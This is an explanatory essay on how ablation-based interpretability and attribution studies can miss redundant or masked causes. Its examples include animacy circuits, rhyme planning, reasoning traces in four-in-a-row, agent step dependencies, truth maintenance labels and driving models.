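A more direct way to look for a backup is to remove a whole circuit and search for another. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) did this for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. They gave four language models pairs of prompts such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for an inanimate cause. They measured whether the models favored nouns for people or for inanimate things.

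In each model, they found a circuit that recovered at least 85 percent of the difference between the two prompts, a faithfulness of at least 0.85. Corrupting just the 20 highest-ranked edges lowered faithfulness to 0.056 or less in every model. To check whether corrupting any 20 important edges would have the same effect, they also corrupted other sets of 20, including 100 random selections from the next 180 edges in the ranking. The most damaging of these left faithfulness at 0.583.

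They then removed either the full circuit or only its top 20 edges and repeated the search on what was left. The table shows the highest faithfulness they could recover.

| Model | Original circuit | After removing the circuit | After removing the top 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.862 | 0.00043 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.921 | 0.00018 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.879 | 0.00007 | 0.056 |
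| Qwen 3 4B | 0.856 | 0.00003 | 0.016 |

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small has backup heads for copying names. A model may therefore have backups for one task but not for another.

Punzo and colleagues caution that their search does not rule out every form of redundancy. A backup might be larger and more spread out, or might appear only with different data or a different measure of success. Their transfer tests make such a backup more plausible. When they changed both the prompts and the possible answers, GPT-2 Small still chose correctly 86 percent of the time, but its original circuit did so only 5 percent. Other parts of the model evidently contribute to judgments about animacy in that setting.

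The key-card example gives another reason for caution, because removing the card blocks both entrances to the office, so a search for another way in finds nothing. The animacy circuits may also contain shared enablers. One of their highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first MLP, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers. Cutting this connection could disable both the original route and any backup. To test for this, researchers could keep the early connections, remove only the later part of the circuit and search again.

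## Does masking affect explanations of plans made by language models and agents?

Researchers test the plans of language models and agents much as they test circuits. They suppress a word the model seems to have planned, cut a paragraph from its written reasoning, drop a step from an agent's history or erase a car from a camera image, then see what changes. Most of these studies remove one thing at a time, so a backup could hide part of the plan. Whether it does depends on what the researchers measure and what they leave in place.

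### Planning a rhyme

Researchers at Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the researchers found activity for rhyming words at the break between the two lines, though they had expected the model to look for a rhyme only at the end of the second line.

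In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic reports that when researchers suppressed the model's activity for "rabbit", it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme.

Suppressing a planned word reveals the plan only if we measure which word the model uses. In an invented example, a model ends the line with "rabbit" 80 percent of the time, with "habit" 15 percent and without a rhyme 5 percent. After we suppress "rabbit", it uses "habit" 90 percent of the time and fails to rhyme 10 percent. The use of "rabbit" falls by 80 percentage points, but the rate of rhyming falls by only 5 because the model usually uses "habit" instead.

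| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line ends in "rabbit" | 80% | 0% | −80 points |
| The line rhymes | 95% | 90% | −5 points |

Someone who checked only whether the line rhymed might conclude that the model hadn't planned ahead. To show that the rhyme depends on a plan, we would have to suppress all the rhyming candidates at once. Inserting "green" has a similar effect, because it overrides whichever rhyme would have replaced the suppressed one.

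*What's the plan?* (2026) measures the rhyme family rather than the exact word, so it would count "rabbit" and "habit" as the same result. To avoid masking, the study uses steering. It adds activity that pushes the model toward a different rhyme family, and so away from all the old rhymes at once.

In the same study, researchers steered models toward particular nouns as answers to questions. This changed how often all 23 models wrote "a" or "an" before the noun. The researchers used pairs of nouns that take different articles. Steering a model from "eye" to "ear" would have left the article unchanged, hiding the article's dependence on the planned noun.

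*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tests whether a rhyme depends on the model's internal activity or on the wording that leads up to it. In models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, steering toward a new rhyme changed both the last word and the wording before it. The researchers then removed the last word and had the models generate it again. With steering on, the models produced the new rhyme about as often after the old wording as after the new wording.

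On its own, this result could reflect masking, because strong steering might produce the rhyme whatever the wording contributes. But with steering off, and so unable to hide the wording's effect, the new wording still led to the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time.

### Deep lookahead in a reasoning trace

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can edit this text, called a reasoning trace, and see whether the answer changes. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty cell of a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins.

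The researchers ran a tournament among 27 models and analyzed 9,696 traces from the 14 whose full reasoning they could see. A language model converted each trace into a tree of the moves considered. A candidate move has depth 1, the opponent's reply has depth 2, and so on. The deepest line in a tree averaged 1.78 moves across models, compared with an earlier estimate of 4 to 6 for human players.

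For three of the models, the researchers then removed paragraphs from the trace and had the model choose again. They always removed the paragraphs that stated the final decision, so that the model could not copy it. The table shows how often each model changed its move when they also removed all or part of the branch about one candidate.

| What they kept of the branch | Branch of the chosen move | Largest other branch |
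|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Paragraphs about depth 1 only | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, plus paragraphs about depth 2 only | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Restoring the shallow paragraphs brought back almost all the original moves, and restoring paragraphs about the opponent's replies added little. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models plan myopically, because they write out deep lookahead but don't use it to choose moves.

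Masking could produce the same figures. If the shallow and deep paragraphs each contain enough information to identify the move, restoring the shallow ones would be enough, and also restoring the deep ones would add nothing. The experiment did not include the one condition that could distinguish the two readings.

| What remains of the chosen branch | Expected if planning is myopic | Expected if deep paragraphs are masked |
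|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Many changes | Many changes |
| Shallow paragraphs | Few changes | Few changes |
| Shallow and deep paragraphs | Few changes | Few changes |
| Deep paragraphs alone | Many changes | Few changes |

The labeling rules make masking plausible. Suppose a trace works through the opponent's replies to a move, finds that none of them helps and ends with "so this move looks strong". The last paragraph names only the candidate move, so it counts as depth 1. The shallow condition would therefore include the verdict but not the search behind it. Because the researchers kept the wording of the remaining paragraphs fixed, the verdict couldn't change when the search was removed. The test can show that the model no longer needs the deep search once it has written the verdict, but not whether the search influenced the verdict.

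As a control, removing the largest other branch changed almost nothing, so the disruption of cutting text doesn't explain the large effect of removing the chosen branch. Removing the chosen branch also ablates its shallow and deep paragraphs together, and the result shows that the trace affects the move. Even then, between 40 and 68 percent of moves stayed the same. The model still had the board position and an opening section that often includes a scan for threats, which may have been enough for it to find the move again. It could write only 64 more tokens (short pieces of text), too few for a new written analysis.

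The best evidence against masking comes from a different part of the study, where the researchers fitted two formulas to the models' choices. The full-tree formula scores the positions at the ends of the tree and works backward, assuming each player picks the best move for their own side. The myopic formula, which scores only the position right after each candidate move, predicted the choices better for all 13 models that had enough data.

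When both formulas favor the same move, we can't tell which kind of information the model used. On turns where they favored different moves, so that one couldn't substitute for the other, only the myopic formula was right 1,236 times and only the full-tree formula 512 times. This makes it less likely that shallow information was hiding the contribution of deep search.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model might still use lookahead in a way the full-tree formula doesn't capture. They also fitted a version that gives deeper positions partial weight and uses a more general set of board patterns. That weight was zero for ten models and 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44 for the other three. The evidence supports myopic planning for most of these models in this game, but it comes more from comparing formulas than from pruning traces. A stronger pruning test would keep the deep paragraphs and remove the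 shallow ones, or cut the trace just before the verdict and let the model continue writing.

### Dependencies between an agent's steps

An agent that searches files, runs programs and sends messages produces a long record of steps. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) represent such a record as a graph to decide which parts of a task an agent could hand to another. They define a later step as dependent on an earlier one if removing the earlier step from the history lowers the later action's expected return by more than a set threshold.

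This is a single ablation, so it misses an OR. Suppose an agent does the following:

1. It looks up which supplier to use.
2. It finds the supplier's address in an email.
3. It finds the same address in a contract.
4. It sends a letter to that address.

If we remove only the email or only the contract, the agent still has the address. Under the definition, there is therefore no arrow from the email or the contract to the letter.

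Yuan and colleagues assume that every step except the last contributes to at least one later decision. They consider this a mild assumption because steps that influence nothing can be discarded without affecting the outcome. We can discard either the email or the contract without affecting the outcome, but not both, because discarding the email makes the contract necessary.

The choice also affects the advice about delegation. The method recommends handing over work at bridge edges, which are connections whose removal splits the graph. If the graph showed both sources of the address, the four steps would form a loop with no bridge edges. Once we discard the email, the remaining steps form a chain and both of its connections are bridge edges, so the task now looks suitable for delegation.

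The system estimates dependencies as the agent works and lets agents fetch earlier results when they need them, so a missed dependency may not cause a failure. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it scored 71.80 on one set of everyday tasks, compared with 53.57 for a single agent. On a set of command-line tasks, it scored 75.50, slightly below the single agent's 76.71. These scores measure how well the agents did the tasks and don't measure whether the estimated dependencies were correct.

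In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test to find out why a group of agents failed. They draw an arrow from an earlier step to a later one only if the earlier step is necessary and sufficient for the later one. A language model judges both conditions by reading the record, without running the agents again.

| How two earlier steps produce a later one | Is each necessary? | Is each sufficient? | Arrows |
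|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | No | Yes | None |
| Both are needed (AND) | Yes | Only if we assume the other is present | Depends on that assumption |

Each step in an OR passes the sufficiency test but gets no arrow because it fails the necessity test. The NESS test would count both steps as causes. Keeping the two test results separate would reveal the OR, since we expect a step with a backup to be sufficient but not necessary.

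Wang and colleagues then look for the decisive error, the earliest one whose correction would have prevented the failure. If no single correction is enough, they choose the error whose correction reduces the failure most. Suppose one agent uses an outdated price in step 3, another makes an arithmetic mistake in step 7, and either error alone makes the answer completely wrong. Correcting only one doesn't improve the answer, so this definition doesn't determine which error is decisive.

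The scoring method detects the pair because it corrects the steps cumulatively. It estimates the outcome after correcting everything up to step 1, then everything up to step 2, and so on. Each step gets credit for the improvement that correcting it adds. Correcting everything up to step 3 doesn't change the outcome, but correcting everything up to step 7 gives the right answer. Step 7 therefore gets all the credit, although step 3 was just as harmful. If the failure had required both errors, step 3 would have received all the credit instead.

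In one of the paper's examples, a group of agents has to find a missing character in a program, and answers "k" when the right answer is a backtick. At step 8, one agent retrieves incomplete definitions of the programming language. Another passes them on at step 9, and a third invents a solution at step 12. Wang and colleagues identify step 12 as decisive because correcting it improves the score most. But the corrections to steps 8 and 9 are already in place by then, so the score doesn't show what correcting step 12 alone would do.

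The method was tested on 184 failed runs, each labeled with one decisive error. On average across six language models, the method found the labeled step in 44.79 percent of automatically generated runs and 20.69 percent of hand-crafted ones, compared with 32.28 and 16.67 percent for the best earlier method. Because each run had only one labeled error, these results can't show whether the method recognizes interchangeable errors.

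*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) uses removal to grade dependencies in an agent's memory instead of discarding those that fail the test. A dependency is strict if the later claim fails without the earlier one, and weak if the earlier claim contributes but the later one can stand without it, for example because other evidence establishes it. In the example with the letter, the email and the contract would each have a weak link to the address. If one of them later proves wrong, the system checks whether another source still supports the address.

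### Records that include the alternatives

An agent system can also store alternative supports from the start, as de Kleer's truth maintenance system does. *BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, 2026) does this for language-model agents that discuss business decisions. It gives each claim the same kind of label, which lists all the claim's minimal sets of supports. In one example, a company cuts the budget for a product launch from 100 million to 40 million. The strategy that relies on paid advertising no longer works, but the separate case for regional partnerships still holds.

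Manivannan generated 600 artificial networks of claims to test whether the program could find everything affected by a change. Each derived claim had one to three alternative sets of supports, and each test withdrew one or two starting facts. A claim counted as affected if any of its sets stopped working, even if another still held. The table compares the full labels with labels that keep only one set per claim, and with a method that flags every claim connected to the change.

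| Method | Affected claims found | Flagged claims that were affected | Networks with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All supports | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One support per claim | 78.58% | 34.04% | 1.33% |
| Everything connected | 100% | 10.47% | 0.33% |

Storing only one set of supports for a claim can cause both missed failures and false alarms. The program doesn't detect the failure of a set that isn't in the label. When the labeled set fails, the claim and everything built on it appear to have lost all support, even though another set may still hold. This probably explains why about two-thirds of the flagged claims were false alarms.

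The perfect score for the full labels depends on complete information about the network. When Manivannan deleted 10 percent of the connections at random, the program found 90.55 percent of the affected claims and got 60.42 percent of the networks completely right. With 30 percent deleted, it got only 23.75 percent completely right. A real system would get its connections from people or language models, either of which may miss some.

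Retinraj (2026), in *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, shows how this happens when the graph comes from an agent's own actions. An agent that needs a supplier might read supplier A's record, see that A is eligible and stop looking, so suppliers B and C never appear in its trace. If A later becomes ineligible, a graph built from that trace can show that the choice needs review but may lack the facts to choose a replacement. Removing steps from the trace wouldn't reveal B or C either, just as deletion doesn't reveal the service door in the key-card example.

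Retinraj tested this on 120 artificial workflows for buying supplies, scheduling jobs and allocating resources. The facts changed four times in each workflow. After each change, the agent's plan counted as correct only if every decision in it was right.

| What the agent used to update its plan | Correct plans, gpt-6-luna | Correct plans, gpt-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| All the current facts | 99.4% | 100% |
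| A graph built from its trace | 87.6% | 73.3% |
| A graph with the correct dependencies | 98.0% | 100% |

The second model did slightly better than the first with all the facts but much worse with the graph built from its trace. It had read 92.6 percent of the relevant records and the first model 99.9 percent, so its graph was missing more dependencies. An agent that gathers only what it needs for the first decision may leave a poor record of its alternatives.

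In a follow-up on 30 of the workflows, the second model got 70.8 percent of plans right using its graph. When Retinraj used the same graph to select the decisions to review but supplied all the current facts, the figure rose to 100 percent. Evidently the right decisions had been selected, and the errors came from the missing facts.

Retinraj then gave the program that builds the graph a directory of all the records and their fields, but not the values in records the agent hadn't read. On 60 new workflows, the second model got every plan right. The first got 84.8 percent right, compared with 99.6 percent when it had all the facts. Listing the options an agent didn't examine can therefore help, but not every model uses the list well.

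### Two reasons to brake

Suppose a car approaches a red light with another car stopped ahead of it. Either the light or the stopped car is reason enough to brake, so if we remove one from the scene, a good driving model still brakes for the other.

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) test which objects influence Alpamayo 1, a model that predicts a car's path, in *What Do They See?*. They take front-camera images from 210 traffic scenes and use image-editing software to remove one object at a time, filling the gap with plausible background. They then run the model on each edited image and calculate the average deviation, which is the mean distance between the path predicted from the original image and the new one over the predicted points.

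To apply this measure to a case with two hazards, suppose a braking car is 2, 3, 3 and 3 meters ahead of its starting point at four moments, while one that keeps going is 4, 8, 12 and 16 meters ahead. The two paths are 2, 5, 9 and 13 meters apart, with a mean of 7.25 meters.

| Object removed | What the car does | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | Brakes | 0 m |
| Stopped car | Brakes | 0 m |
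| Both | Keeps going | 7.25 m |

Each edited image is missing only one object, so a ranking based on these images would place the light and the stopped car last, below any object whose removal shifts the path by a few centimeters.

Removing red lights shifted the path by 0.758 meters on average, compared with 0.229 meters for green lights. The red-light average probably understates the influence of red lights, because it includes any scenes where the model would have braked for something else. That other reason to brake could come from outside the image, since the model also receives the car's recent motion and may keep slowing a car that is already slowing down, even without the light.

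When Panda and colleagues repeated the test with different random seeds, only about 6 percent of objects kept their exact rank. They infer that the model rarely relies on a single object. Masking would fit this explanation, because objects that each justify the same response would all have deviations near zero, so their order would be random. But objects with no influence could also change rank by chance. Removing pairs of objects would distinguish these two cases, because the path would shift only if the objects had been masking each other's effects.

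*What Do They See?* measures objects one by one, but in some scenes no single object explains the car's behavior. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) set out to remove the key object from scenes in the DriveLM dataset, but most samples had no single, removable object that the driving model's own reasoning would identify as relevant. The researchers instead used another dataset and removed objects that the models mentioned in their reasoning. This makes the test possible, but if a model mentions only the red light, researchers have no reason to test the stopped car.

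A simulator makes it easier to test combinations of changes. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, a system in which a language model uses a simulator to explain why a car acted as it did. The model can remove a vehicle, add one or make one behave differently. After each simulation, it drafts an explanation and either runs another simulation or stops.

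AXIS would have trouble explaining why a car brakes when two vehicles each give it a reason to. The removal query accepts only one vehicle, and each simulation restarts from the original observations, so removing one vehicle and then the other never removes both at once. The simulations would show the language model that the car still brakes when either vehicle is removed alone.

The system has other ways to find the answer. The language model could have the simulator test what would have happened if the car had not slowed down. A collision in that simulation would explain why the car had to brake, but it might show only the vehicle that the car would hit first. The language model also receives the positions and speeds of the visible vehicles, so it could name either vehicle as a reason to brake, but this would be a guess based on general knowledge of driving, not on the simulations.

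Gyevnár and colleagues report that AXIS improved the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7 percent for all five language models tested, as judged by another language model. AXIS could test for masking directly if its removal query accepted several vehicles. Their scenarios contain at most five vehicles. If one of these is the car whose behavior we want to explain, there are at most 15 combinations of the others to remove.
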